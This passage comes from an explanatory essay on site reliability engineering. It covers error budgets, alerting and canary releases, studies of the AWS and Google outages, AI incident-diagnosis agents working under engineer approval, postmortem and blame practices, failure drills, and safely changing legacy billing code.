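| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Alert the engineer on duty at once |
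| 10% | 3 days | 1 | File a ticket for the next working day |

In a total outage, the average failure rate over the past hour passes the alert threshold of 1.44% after about 52 seconds, so the engineer on duty gets an alert quickly. A fault that affects one request in a thousand stays below the threshold and can wait until morning. The alert rule distinguishes the two cases without any information about the cause.

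The company also decides in advance what to do when the budget runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model policy for an online game. If the game has used more than its budget over the past four weeks, the team stops all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the game meets its objective again. Any single incident that uses over 20% of the budget requires a postmortem, a written account of the failure and what will change. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so a freeze removes the most likely source of new outages even if nobody has found the cause of the earlier ones.

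Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a release freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable afterward. A large batch also makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure. A company can avoid some of this by slowing releases while it still has some error budget left. Either way, the budget only affects releases if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

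Budgets also help a team choose what to fix. Google describes an imaginary game company where a bad release uses 13% of the four-week budget and a database server failure uses 65%. The company has two or three bad releases a year but has had only one server failure in five years, so bad releases use about twice as much of the budget over time. The team can work this out without knowing why either kind of failure happens, though it will need to know more to prevent them.

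### What the numbers miss

A service can meet its objective while performing very poorly for some users. In one of Google's examples, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests take 20 times as long, and the average doesn't reveal that the slow ones are getting slower. Engineers therefore also look at percentiles. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of requests finish, so it is much more sensitive to slow requests than the average is.

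Percentiles don't help when a fault affects one small group. Suppose customers in one country send 0.05% of all requests, and all of their requests fail for a month. These failures use only half of the error budget for a 99.9% objective, a burn rate of 0.5, and set off none of the alerts in the table. The company can set separate objectives for different groups of customers, but the smaller the group, the more its figures fluctuate. At 99.9%, a service that gets ten requests an hour is allowed only seven failures in 30 days, and a single failure would immediately alert the engineer on duty.

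Some companies add artificial requests to have enough to measure. But if a fault affects only real users' requests, the successful artificial ones can hide it.

The worst omissions from a service's indicators are harms that nobody thought to measure. Google discusses an app that shows one user's private contacts to another, which is serious enough to justify taking the whole service down. An indicator that counts successful requests would count each disclosure as a success, as it would a wrong answer from an AI service. A company can look for such gaps by comparing its indicators with complaints. In one comparison Google describes, customers filed 40 support tickets on a day when the service used none of its error budget.

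Google now uses AI to make this comparison faster. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Detectr, a system that reads support tickets, forums and social media, groups related complaints and reports possible outages to the responsible team. Engineers have learned of many outages mainly through Detectr. It can find a harm that no indicator covers, but only after users complain about it.

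Measuring each component separately can also miss a major outage in which no single component fails. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. One remedy is to measure whether users complete a whole task, such as finding a product and buying it. This is harder than counting errors, because the logs may not show whether a fault or a distraction made someone give up on a purchase.

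### Trying changes on a few users first

Since changes cause so many outages, engineers want to find out what a change does before it reaches every user. Tests catch some faults, but test systems never match the real one exactly. In a canary release, the company first runs the change on a small share of traffic and compares the results with those from the rest. If a new version fails 20% of its requests but gets only 5% of the traffic, its failures affect 1% of all requests.

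Google's *Canarying Releases* advises comparing the old and new versions side by side, because in a before-and-after comparison a busy evening could look like a fault in the new version. The canary release also has to run for long enough and under typical conditions, since some faults appear only under heavy load and may not show up in a quiet hour.

A canary release is an experiment that partly replaces the need to predict every component a change might disturb. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. At CloudKitchens, more than 80% of service releases now use this method. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, recommend it partly as protection against faulty AI-written code.

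A gradual rollout tests only the code that runs during it. On May 29, 2025, Google began releasing a new feature in the software that checks whether cloud customers are within their usage limits. Google released it region by region and saw no problem, because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, according to the company's explanation quoted in Willison (2025). Somebody made such a change on June 12, and many Google Cloud products started returning errors.

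If a new version causes trouble, engineers can usually roll it back to the previous version, so users don't have to wait while engineers find the defect. If the errors stop, they also learn that the cause is probably in the changes they removed.

Rollback becomes riskier as companies release more code. Google's engineers expect AI to quadruple the volume of changes, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that undoing one change could also remove dozens of later changes, including security fixes. They recommend switches that turn off a single feature, and AI tools that quickly write a targeted repair. A switch keeps the main advantage of rollback because engineers only have to know which feature is at fault, but a targeted repair requires a person or tool to diagnose the defect first.

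### Preparing people to respond

Before a new product opens to the public, a readiness review checks whether the company can run it. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes how a website for following Santa's journey sent 25 times the normal peak traffic to Google's satellite-image service on Christmas Eve 2011. A team may know its own code well without knowing how a sudden surge of visitors will affect the services it depends on. Google therefore set up a group of engineers to advise on launches. According to the chapter, such a group makes sense only for companies that launch often, because otherwise most of what they learn from one launch is out of date by the next. A review adds experience that the product team lacks, but reviewers can ask only about problems they can think of.

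Engineers take turns being on call for a set period, so that someone is responsible for responding to the service's alerts. This also gives each engineer regular practice with faults outside their own code and a reason to keep their mental model up to date, and it shows the team what its members don't know. But an engineer on call may still lack the knowledge to fix a problem, as those on weekend duty in Robillard's study found.

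A runbook, or playbook, supplies some of that knowledge as instructions for handling a particular alert or task, so that an engineer can reuse a colleague's earlier diagnosis. It works well when the problem is the one its author had in mind and the system hasn't changed much since. *AI in SRE* (Malesevic and Heiser, May 2026) describes AI agents at Google that revise runbooks according to how engineers use them during incidents, and that write new ones afterward.

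An engineer following a correct runbook can still cause a disaster if the tools allow it. In February 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, was following an established playbook to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer entered one input incorrectly and removed more servers than intended.

When no runbook fits, the engineer has to find out where the fault is. Distributed tracing helps by following individual requests through the system. The software gives each request an identifier, which every component passes on to the next. Each component also records when it started and finished work on the request. Together, these records might show that a slow payment spent nine of its ten seconds waiting for a database that the payment team didn't know it used. Engineers can see this without having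 to remember how the components fit together. However, the trace doesn't show why the database was slow, and it can't show a dependency that no recorded request has used.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A failure at AWS shows how much engineers may still have to work out for themselves. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that AWS sells to customers and uses in many of its other services. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the address of a machine to contact. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automation that keeps those addresses up to date. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new list of machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest list into use.

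On the night of October 19 one Enactor became unusually slow. It had checked only at the start that its list was newer than the one in use. Meanwhile a faster Enactor put a much newer list into use and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then replaced the new list with its old one, which the faster Enactor deleted. This left DynamoDB's main name in the region with no addresses, and the automation couldn't repair it.

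New connections began failing at 11:48 p.m. The engineers started investigating immediately and identified DNS as the source by 12:38 a.m. Those 50 minutes alone exceed the total downtime a 99.9% objective allows in a month. The outage had also broken some of the internal tools the engineers needed for recovery, so they had to get those working before restoring the addresses at 2:25 a.m.

By then the trouble had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2 manages its physical servers through leases that it has to keep renewing, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. Many leases had expired by the time DynamoDB came back, and EC2 tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. After trying several remedies, the engineers limited incoming work and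 restarted some of the machines that managed the leases. By 5:28 a.m. EC2 had renewed all the leases.

The recovery then caused another failure. New virtual machines were starting before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks marked working machines as failed and took them out of service. The machines returned when they passed the next check, then failed again. The engineers' monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but they didn't switch off the automatic removals until 9:36. Most services had recovered by the following afternoon, more than 14 hours after the start.

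Some effects reached well beyond Northern Virginia. Customers in every region couldn't use a certain type of login to run queries on Redshift, a data-analysis service, because a defect made Redshift call a system in Northern Virginia every time. Customers also couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours. AWS had designed its support site to work without a subsystem if it stopped responding, but the subsystem kept responding with invalid answers.

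AWS doesn't state which of these dependencies its engineers already knew about. The missing recovery procedure suggests they had not prepared for EC2 losing so many leases at once, and AWS is now building tests for that recovery. Traces of ordinary traffic to customers' virtual machines might not have helped, because machines already running kept working without DynamoDB. The problem appeared when EC2 had to rebuild many leases quickly, which it doesn't normally do.

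An outage can also disable the tools people use to detect and report it, as some engineers at the STELLA workshop had found. Google's outage of June 2025 took down the page where the company reports outages, so the first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, and it failed too, according to a Google report reproduced on Ventrata's status page. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping some monitoring and communication on separate infrastructure, provided they know what that infrastructure depends on.

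Engineers can misdiagnose a failure even when their monitors work. CircleID's *Configuration Chaos* reports that a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 was at first mistaken for an attack. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces it to a change in database permissions.

### AI agents that diagnose incidents

Engineers spend much of their time in such incidents collecting evidence, and Google has begun giving this work to AI agents. When an alert arrives, the agents have about two minutes to search logs, recent changes, dependencies and similar past incidents, and to attach what they find. Another system suggests a likely cause to the engineer on duty, and ways to check it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that, in a controlled comparison, these suggestions reduced the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. They also report a reduction of roughly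 44% from a tool that gathers the relevant evidence on one screen, for the incidents it supports. They don't explain how they made that second comparison, so the 10% figure is more trustworthy.

An agent called AI Operator goes further by investigating the alert, forming and testing hypotheses, and choosing an action, such as moving traffic away from a faulty site. It may carry out the action itself in minor incidents, but critical operations need an engineer's approval. A separate control system does a dry run of the action and, if the risk looks too high, asks an engineer to decide. Engineers can also pause all the agents at once.

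AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. Google tests it every night on recent ones and counts its answer as correct only if it names exactly the right action, including which version of which program to roll back. The paper doesn't give the success rate, so it is hard to judge how much of an experienced engineer's diagnostic skill the agent has.

Agents may also help decide when something is wrong. Malesevic and Heiser say that one fixed threshold can't suit every customer of a cloud service, so Google is adding alerts for behavior that is unusual for the service. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues caution that such methods can easily flag a new feature or an ordinary shift in traffic as a fault. This is one reason Google also uses customers' complaints as input.

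The larger disagreement is over what engineers will still need to know. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the volume of work, and want engineers to design the limits within which agents act. This makes sense for routine incidents, but AI Operator hands over the cases it can't solve, and an engineer who no longer handles routine alerts will have had less practice when one arrives. The engineer doesn't have to start from scratch, because AI Operator provides a written record of its investigation, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). At AWS, though, the engineers had to restart parts of an overloaded system without making things worse, and they had no procedure to follow. A company that relies on agents for everyday incidents will need to give its engineers that kind of practice another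 way, such as through failure drills.

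## Investigating failures and rehearsing them

Engineers can hold a false belief about a system for years without noticing, because nothing they do depends on it. They often find out only when something breaks. SNAFUcatchers describes failures as pointers to important weaknesses in people's understanding. A failure doesn't show what kind of mistake people have made, so somebody has to investigate.

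Surprises teach engineers more when they contradict what the engineers believed about a system. A disk that fills up earlier than expected is annoying, but it fits what engineers already believe about disks. Learning that setting up one test server can disable hundreds of working ones is much more unsettling.

### The Apache update

One company in the 2017 STELLA workshop managed its servers with Chef, a tool that keeps many machines consistent with shared instructions called recipes. Its engineers tried to set up a single new server for testing, but the setup failed because the company's stored version of Apache, the software that serves web pages, didn't work with a new application. They changed the setup instructions to install the newest version of Apache instead.

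The engineers believed installing one server couldn't affect the others, but the default setting applied the Apache upgrade to the whole fleet. Chef checked for new recipes every ten minutes, found the one containing the upgrade and began updating several hundred servers. The new version of Apache failed to start on those servers.

Chef staggered the updates so that the servers wouldn't all update at once, so the site slowed down gradually. While the engineers worked on the problem, they had to consider how many more machines they could lose. They had also lost some of their monitoring tools, which needed Apache too. Restarting Apache worked, but clearing up all the effects took several hours.

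The investigation afterward found that the site had stayed up because automatic updates were broken on a few servers, which had kept running the old version. The engineers found it ironic that the site had depended on misconfigured servers.

SNAFUcatchers calls this kind of vulnerability dark debt. It lies in how components interact, and nobody recognizes it until something fails. Unlike technical debt, it isn't visible in any one component's code. Nobody could have found the Apache problem by examining only the new version of Apache or only the update schedule, since each was harmless without the other.

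Another of the workshop's cases shows how indirect such interactions can be. A company's main server became so slow that even simple commands took minutes. A separate program that collected log messages had fallen behind, and messages were backing up on the server. This wouldn't normally have mattered much, but the company had also installed a tool that recorded every command its engineers typed, partly to help with later investigations. Each command now had to wait while the tool tried to write to the blocked log. These delays also slowed the engineers' search for the fault, and they didn't consider the log collector until late in the search.

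Design, code review and testing miss some of the interactions that create dark debt. According to SNAFUcatchers, the companies had already used these methods on the systems that failed. The methods may well catch many other interactions, though. SNAFUcatchers' claim that people can't recognize dark debt when they create it also seems too strong. A reviewer who knew about the default setting might have stopped the Apache change, but it is hard to get that reviewer to look at a change that everyone else considers harmless.

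### How engineers search for a fault

*Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015) studied how engineers at the online marketplace Etsy handled an outage during the 2014 holiday shopping season. A summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the timeline. Just after 1 p.m. on December 4, people began reporting that the homepage was showing generic trending items instead of each user's personalized feed. By 1:18 the engineers had noticed that a request for the page's sidebar was much slower than before. At 1:32 they traced the errors to a single closed shop.

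Four minutes later they found that the homepage needed data about that shop because the sidebar promoted Etsy's blog, and a post there linked to the shop. Etsy normally kept copies of such data, but it didn't keep copies of error messages, so every visit to the homepage triggered a full new request for the missing shop. The engineers took down the post and had the sidebar running again without the blog section by 2:15.

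In the failure Allspaw studied, eight engineers discussed five hypotheses, and after each one they looked for evidence that would confirm or refute it. Allspaw found that they started by looking for a recent change that could explain the problem, and widened the search if they found none. They then tended to follow whichever idea came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled a recent incident or a memorable old one. When they changed code, they trusted a colleague's review more than automated tests, and twice they didn't wait for the tests to finish.

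Checking recent changes first is sensible because they cause so many outages, but it can mislead people. *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* uses engineers' chat logs to examine four incidents at internet companies, and describes two in detail. In one, search and several other services became slow. Some engineers blamed the system that keeps frequently used data in memory, while others suspected the network. A network engineer who had better measurements then confirmed that traffic between the company's two data centers was unusually high.

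About an hour into the incident, somebody remembered that the company had changed its backups earlier that week. The backups now went from one data center to the other over a connection the rest of the site also used. They ran weekly, so the change had caused no trouble until that night.

In the other incident, a small share of requests disappeared. The engineers had recently added a rule that sent some traffic to test machines. The new rule had reactivated an old one, which sent requests to a machine that no longer existed. A network engineer removed both rules and the errors stopped, but the group never agreed on why two supposedly independent rules had interacted.

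Across the four incidents, engineers quickly proposed many hypotheses and acted on some of them before they were sure. Wrong hypotheses often produced information that helped with another one. People from different specialties widened the range of explanations. The engineers also gave priority to recent changes even when the evidence may have favored something else. Chat logs show only what people chose to write down, and four cases can't establish how common any of this is. But the pattern fits the Etsy outage, and it suggests that a group can fail to find a fault because the person with the right access hasn't joined yet.

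Engineers responding to an incident also accept much weaker evidence than they would when debugging, because they want to restore the service first. *Dear researchers* (Hochstein, 2026) describes an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. Before the engineers had found the real cause, they got the service running by making it choose a random local address for each connection. The engineer who described the fix called it "insane". Meanwhile, the company had wrongly blamed an outside provider on its status page. For now, AI diagnosis tools give responders more uncertain evidence to weigh. Hochstein, who responds to incidents professionally, finds that they work only some of the time and that it's hard to tell from their answers how far to trust them.

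### Investigating a failure step by step

Before anything breaks, a company should decide which failures it will investigate. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers, including any loss of data, an outage that takes too long to resolve, and a fault that monitoring failed to detect. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, also recommends investigating near misses, because they are as useful as accidents and much easier to study. All the incidents discussed at the STELLA workshop were near misses, which engineers had contained before they became full outages.

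Investigators first save the logs, the chat messages, the graphs that engineers looked at and the time of each change. Conversations in the office usually leave no record, and people under stress often misremember what happened, so it helps to talk to those involved soon afterward. *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016) describes Etsy's process, in which the people closest to the event draft a timeline and someone who wasn't involved leads the meeting about it. That person first talks privately with anyone who might expect to be blamed.

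The participants then reconstruct what each responder saw and believed. Etsy's facilitators ask "how" more than "why", because "why" tends to make people justify themselves. If an engineer says something looked a little off, the facilitator asks what exactly they saw, and if an engineer says they knew what to do, the facilitator asks how they knew. After the Apache failure, a facilitator could have asked which servers the engineers expected the new recipe to affect, and what had happened the last time they changed one. The change looked safe to the engineers, and pointing out that somebody should have checked the default setting doesn't explain why.

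Etsy's guide advises against merging these accounts into one official story. Differences between them show where people's mental models differ. A network engineer and a database engineer may both be right about the part they saw.

With the accounts side by side, investigators can list the conditions that contributed to the failure. For the Apache incident, these would include the incompatible version, the default setting, the automatic updates and the belief that one server couldn't affect the rest. Listing what limited the damage, such as the staggered updates, is also useful. SNAFUcatchers found that companies' postmortems seldom covered anything beyond code and architecture, such as staffing, deadlines or management.

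The next task is to correct the group's shared understanding of the system. Etsy's facilitators ask how many people in the room knew about all the parts involved, and they encourage people to ask about terms that everyone else seems to understand. The company then shares the notes with all its staff, including those who will face a similar problem later.

Etsy discussed repairs only after going through the timeline of the failure, which took 35 to 40 minutes of a one-hour meeting. It asked people to write down their ideas for fixes and hold them until then, because many no longer made sense once the timeline was finished. A small group met about two working days later to choose repairs that were specific and had a deadline. Allspaw and colleagues warn against adding a graph to a dashboard after every failure, because each new graph makes the important signals harder to notice.

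Etsy says the goal is to learn, and that a good meeting may produce no repairs. Google puts much more weight on prevention, and its senior engineers check whether each action plan is adequate. Etsy has a point, because a hasty fix can make the system more complicated and cause new failures. But an investigation of the Apache incident that left the default setting alone would be hard to defend. Someone should also test each repair before closing it. In this case, they could change the recipe for one test server and confirm that no other server updates.

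### The dispute over root causes

Google's reviewers also ask whether a postmortem has gone deep enough to find the root cause. Some engineers think investigators shouldn't be looking for one. *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, explains the disagreement by criticizing the HSE's guide to investigations. The HSE defines a root cause as the initiating event or failing from which all the others spring, and says it usually lies in management, planning or organization. It compares an accident to a row of falling dominoes, and says that if investigators remove only the immediate cause, the same accident will happen again, as a weed grows back from its root.

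The Five Whys, which Toyota made famous, is a popular way to look for a root cause. Investigators ask why the failure happened, then ask why that answer was true, and continue about five times. But each question usually has several true answers. In the Apache case, asking why the servers stopped could lead to the faulty update, the default setting or the engineers' mistaken belief, depending on who answers. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012) argues that complex failures have several contributing causes, all of them necessary, and no root cause.

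*The problem with a root cause is that it explains too much* (2024) adds that the supposed root causes are present all the time, while the system works most of the time. The workshop's vulnerabilities had existed for weeks or months before they did any harm. An investigator who blames the outage on one of them still has to explain why it didn't happen the month before.

Part of this dispute is about words. The HSE accepts that accidents have many causes and rejects "human error" as a sufficient explanation, and Google writes "root cause(s)". A commenter on the Kitchen Soap post who started work in the nuclear industry around 1994 wrote that even then the training taught people to expect two or three root causes plus contributing ones.

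Surfing Complexity argues that investigators should study how people normally keep a large system working despite its faults, and strengthen that ability. It argues that trying to find and remove a root cause that keeps producing faults achieves little, because the system contains many hidden faults and the next outage will probably involve a different combination.

This is plausible for outages like the Apache one, but some failures repeat. The reader from the nuclear industry had investigated a supplier whose tests checked carefully for unintended effects of a software change but hardly checked that the change did what it was meant to do. The same weakness had caused several problems within about two years, so fixing the tests was the right response. Another reader said the problems at their companies were more basic, such as nobody watching an important measurement. A company can fix a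 recurring weakness without believing it was the only cause, and can also study how its engineers coped.

### Blame and accountability

All of these methods depend on people describing honestly what they did. A blameless postmortem looks for the conditions that led to a failure without accusing a person or team of bad behavior. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy* explains that engineers who expect punishment leave out details. Managers then know less about how people really work, the hidden problems remain, and somebody else makes the same mistake later.

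A Google engineer once released a change that, despite thorough testing, took down a critical service for four minutes. Colleagues rewarded the engineer, who had quickly rolled it back, with two bonuses and a round of applause at a company meeting in 2014.

Critics object that such a policy excuses careless people. Kitchen Soap replies that engineers are still accountable, because they have to explain fully what they did and help prevent a repeat. They know more about their own mistake than anyone else, and most are keen to spare their colleagues the same experience.

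This is a good answer for someone who made an honest mistake, but it is less convincing for someone who repeatedly ignores rules. In the comments on the 2012 post, Kitchen Soap quotes a safety review of Air France. Pilots told the reviewers that line managers had no power to hold them accountable for improper actions, and a small percentage of captains routinely ignored some rules. The same review found that some pilots saw flight-data monitoring as policing rather than a way to improve safety, so an organization can have too little accountability in some areas and too much fear in others.

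SNAFUcatchers distinguishes blame, which links a person or thing to a bad outcome, from a sanction, which is a penalty. Many companies that call their reviews blameless mean that nobody will be punished, and even that tends to hold only for small failures. When the losses are large, senior managers take over and the meeting can turn into a performance. *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* warns of the opposite problem, where people become too polite to mention mistakes. It seems best for a company to say in advance which conduct it will punish, such as deliberate harm or concealment, and to decide on any punishment outside the meeting where engineers explain what happened.

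### Rehearsing failures

An investigation mostly teaches the people who take part. To pass the experience on, Google often has new engineers play the Wheel of Misfortune, in which a group reenacts an old incident from its postmortem, taking the roles of the original responders. The person who led the real response attends to make the exercise more realistic. The exercise takes few resources and can't break anything, but participants work only with a description of the system.

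Google also breaks real systems on purpose. Its reliability engineers founded the Disaster Recovery Testing program (DiRT) in 2006. According to *Google DiRT*, they had realized that a simulated emergency is much easier to analyze than a real one. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes DiRT as an annual, company-wide event that lasts several days. Some exercises test people more than machines. *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013) reports that the 2007 scenario was a zombie attack on a data center, in which the company had to cope without some of the staff it relied on.

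Netflix popularized a related practice called chaos engineering. Its program Chaos Monkey shuts down working servers at random during office hours, when engineers can respond, so teams have to build services that can survive losing a server. Chaos engineers treat such a test as an experiment. They pick a measure of normal service, such as how many videos people start watching each second, and predict that it will hold steady when they cause a particular fault. If it doesn't, they learn that their understanding of the system was wrong.

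Even a carefully planned drill can cause an outage. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a drill in which engineers wanted to find out which services had hidden dependencies on a test database. To limit the possible harm, they blocked access to only one database out of a hundred. Within minutes, people inside and outside Google couldn't reach key systems. Nobody had foreseen this, so the engineers seem to have assumed that nothing important needed the database.

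The engineers assumed that the drill was responsible and stopped it immediately. They then tried to undo the permissions change. Merscher's *SRE book notes* records that Google had never tried its rollback procedures in a test environment, and they turned out to be flawed. The drill therefore exposed the hidden dependencies it was meant to find, along with a weakness in the plan for ending it. Blocking 1% of the databases was also less safe than it sounded, because the number of databases is a poor guide to how many services need each one.

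A stopping rule is useful only if the engineers have a working way to stop. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends preparing a "big red button", one simple step that reverses an action, before doing anything risky. An engineer at Google once narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging their desktop computer before a bad change could spread.

### How the practices decay, and whether they work

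Companies can keep up these routines long after people have stopped learning from them. Postmortems sit in a library that hardly anyone reads, which one engineer at the STELLA workshop called a "write-only memory". Repairs go onto a to-do list that people may not look at again. At some companies, a postmortem has shrunk to one person filling in a template. Teams also treat each incident separately, so they may never notice that five outages involved the same default setting.

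To get postmortems read, Google features one each month in a newsletter and runs reading clubs that discuss incidents from months or years ago. It considers a postmortem nobody has reviewed to be no better than one that was never written. Etsy judged its postmortem meetings by asking whether at least one person had learned something that would affect their work, and whether at least half of those present would come to another. These tests are easy to pass, and a pleasant meeting could pass them without making the system any safer.

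Drills become less useful when people rehearse only failures they already know. *Real Breaking* describes a drill in which a team spent four to five hours dealing with database failures modeled on ones it had seen before. The organizers then announced that it was over, but secretly decided to test the fallbacks, the backup arrangements for when a database fails. The surprise made the drill more realistic, but organizers can only surprise others with faults they have thought of. Nobody at the company in the Apache case would have planned a drill for an update they believed to be harmless. Random shutdowns like Netflix's help a little because their timing is unplanned, but someone still chooses the kind of fault.

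There isn't much evidence that any of this reduces outages. Google says it is confident that its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages, but it gives no figures, and it was improving its software and monitoring at the same time. The workshop's participants all agreed that postmortems were essential to their work, but they had all invested heavily in them, and SNAFUcatchers found no consensus on what makes a postmortem succeed. Hochstein says the best research on incident response comes from people who study fields such as aviation and emergency medicine, and asks software researchers for detailed case studies of outages.

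The evidence is better for single discoveries. Google's drill revealed dependencies its engineers hadn't known about, and the Apache investigation found servers that everyone had wrongly assumed were updating themselves. To check whether the knowledge has spread, a company can give an old incident to engineers who weren't there, tell them only what the original responders knew at the start, and see whether they find the fault faster than the responders did.

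## Changing old code that no one remembers

Sooner or later, someone has to change a part of the system that none of the current engineers has worked on. Engineers call this legacy code, which usually means old code whose authors have left, often written in a language that few people still learn. Michael Feathers's *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004) instead defines it simply as code without tests.

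Many programs fit one definition but not the other. By Feathers's definition, untested code written last week is already legacy code, while a forty-year-old payroll program with thorough tests isn't. His definition is more practical, because a team can add tests but usually can't bring back the people who wrote the code. But it doesn't account for lost knowledge of why the code behaves as it does. Tests can show that the payroll program pays some employees a day early without showing why anybody wanted that.

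*Software Maintenance as Materialization of Common Knowledge* describes code that runs for years without anyone maintaining it, and code that stays in the system but never runs, such as a routine for recovering from an error that never happens. An engineer who finds an unfamiliar routine may not be able to tell which kind it is, so deleting it is risky.

Organizations keep old code mainly because it contains business rules they have recorded nowhere else. An insurer's program might calculate certain pensions differently because of a court settlement in 1987. Once the people who negotiated the settlement have retired, the program may be the only record of the rule. A team that wrote a replacement from the current manual would leave the rule out, and would probably learn of the error from pensioners' complaints.

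### Making a safe change

Suppose a wholesaler of electronic parts is moving its billing system to a newer programming language. The old system, in Python, includes this function:

```
def invoice_total(lines):
    total = 0
    for quantity, price in lines:        # price in cents
        total += int(quantity * price)   # int() drops the fraction
    return total
```

A customer orders 15 parts at 2.5 cents, 7 at 4.1 cents and 9 at 3.3 cents. The exact amounts are 37.5, 28.7 and 29.7 cents, which add up to 95.9, so most people would expect a bill for 96 cents. The function drops the fraction of a cent from each line and returns 37 + 28 + 29 = 94. This looks like a bug, and the engineer moving the code is tempted to fix it.

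Before changing the code, the engineer needs to run it without side effects. In a real system, the function might fetch its prices from the company's database and send the invoice as soon as it has a total. Feathers recommends looking for a seam, a place where you can change what the program does without editing the code there. For example, if the program receives its database connection from outside, the engineer can give it a fake database with three prices in it. Old code often has no convenient seam, so the engineer has to make a small change to create one. That change is risky because no tests exist yet to catch a mistake.

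The next job is to write characterization tests, which record what the existing code does, whether or not that is correct. Feathers's method is to write a test with a guess in it, run it, and learn the real answer from the failure. Here the engineer guesses 96, sees that the function returns 94, and puts 94 in the test. The test will then fail if anyone changes the result later, though it doesn't show that 94 is right.

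Then the engineer looks for the reason for the rounding. The version history shows that somebody added it nine years ago with the note "match Harlow's totals" and a ticket number from a system the company no longer has. Nobody in engineering has heard of Harlow, but someone in accounts knows it is the company's largest customer. Harlow's software recalculates every invoice by the same rule and rejects any that differs by a cent, so fixing the apparent bug would have stopped Harlow from paying.

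So the engineer keeps the rule and writes the new version with a standard function that rounds down. All the tests pass. As a last check, the engineer runs both versions on the past year's 80,000 invoices, without sending the new invoices to anyone. The results match on all but 312, all of which include a refund. A refund for 15 parts comes to −37.5 cents. Python's `int()` drops the fraction and gives −37, but rounding down gives −38, so a customer who returned the parts would get back a cent more than they had paid.

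Nobody had written a test for refunds because nobody had thought of them. Real inputs are valuable because they can contain cases that nobody thought to test, although a year of invoices won't include one that comes up every ten years.

The company can now replace the old system piece by piece. It might send a few small customers' invoices through the new function, keep the old one ready in case the new one fails, and move on to the next customers or the next function once the results look right. Programmers often call this the strangler fig approach, after a plant that grows around a tree and eventually replaces it. The engineer should also write the reason for the rounding next to the code, so the next person doesn't have to track down the same colleague in accounts to learn it.

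### Leaving, wrapping or replacing

Instead of replacing an old system, a company can wrap it, which means putting a modern interface around the old code so that new programs never deal with it directly.

| Choice | What speaks for it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | It works, and the rules seldom change | Each year fewer people can repair it |
| Wrap it | New programs can use it without anyone changing its rules | The company now has to maintain the wrapper as well |
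| Replace it gradually | Each step is small, and engineers can undo it | Both systems run side by side for years, and the project may stop halfway |
| Replace it all at once | Nobody has to build temporary links between old and new | Any faults reach every user at the same time |

Some US federal systems suggest that agencies can put off replacing old software until the knowledge they need to replace it is nearly gone. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that the Social Security Administration had rehired retired employees to maintain programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. In 2019 the GAO listed the ten federal systems most in need of modernization, which were between 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. A new list in 2025 had 11 systems. Eight used outdated programming languages, seven had known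 security weaknesses and four relied on unsupported hardware or software. The GAO picked the listed systems because they were in bad shape, so they don't show what a typical old system is like.

Replacing an old system all at once can go wrong quickly. The British bank TSB still ran on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it. Sabadell wanted TSB to use a version of its own platform, and over a weekend in April 2018 TSB moved most of its roughly 5.2 million customers at once. The data arrived intact, but the new platform began failing immediately. Many customers couldn't get into their accounts, and TSB didn't return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 two British regulators fined it £48.65 million.

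TSB's board had asked the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. The firm's 2019 report found that the board had accepted a new date only four months later than the original, although parts of the work were as much as seven months behind. Testers had also tested only one of the platform's two data centers under heavy use.

Comparing old and new records, as the wholesaler did, would probably not have prevented TSB's failure, because the records were fine. The bank didn't know how the new platform would behave with millions of people using it. A canary release to some of its customers would have let the bank find out with much less harm.

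### The AI-assisted rewrites of 2026

Experienced engineers long advised against full rewrites. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) quotes a 2000 essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky, who called rewriting code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (Gergely) describes a typical rewrite in which the team estimates nine months but takes 18 with luck, because colleagues keep adding features to the old program and the new one has to catch up.

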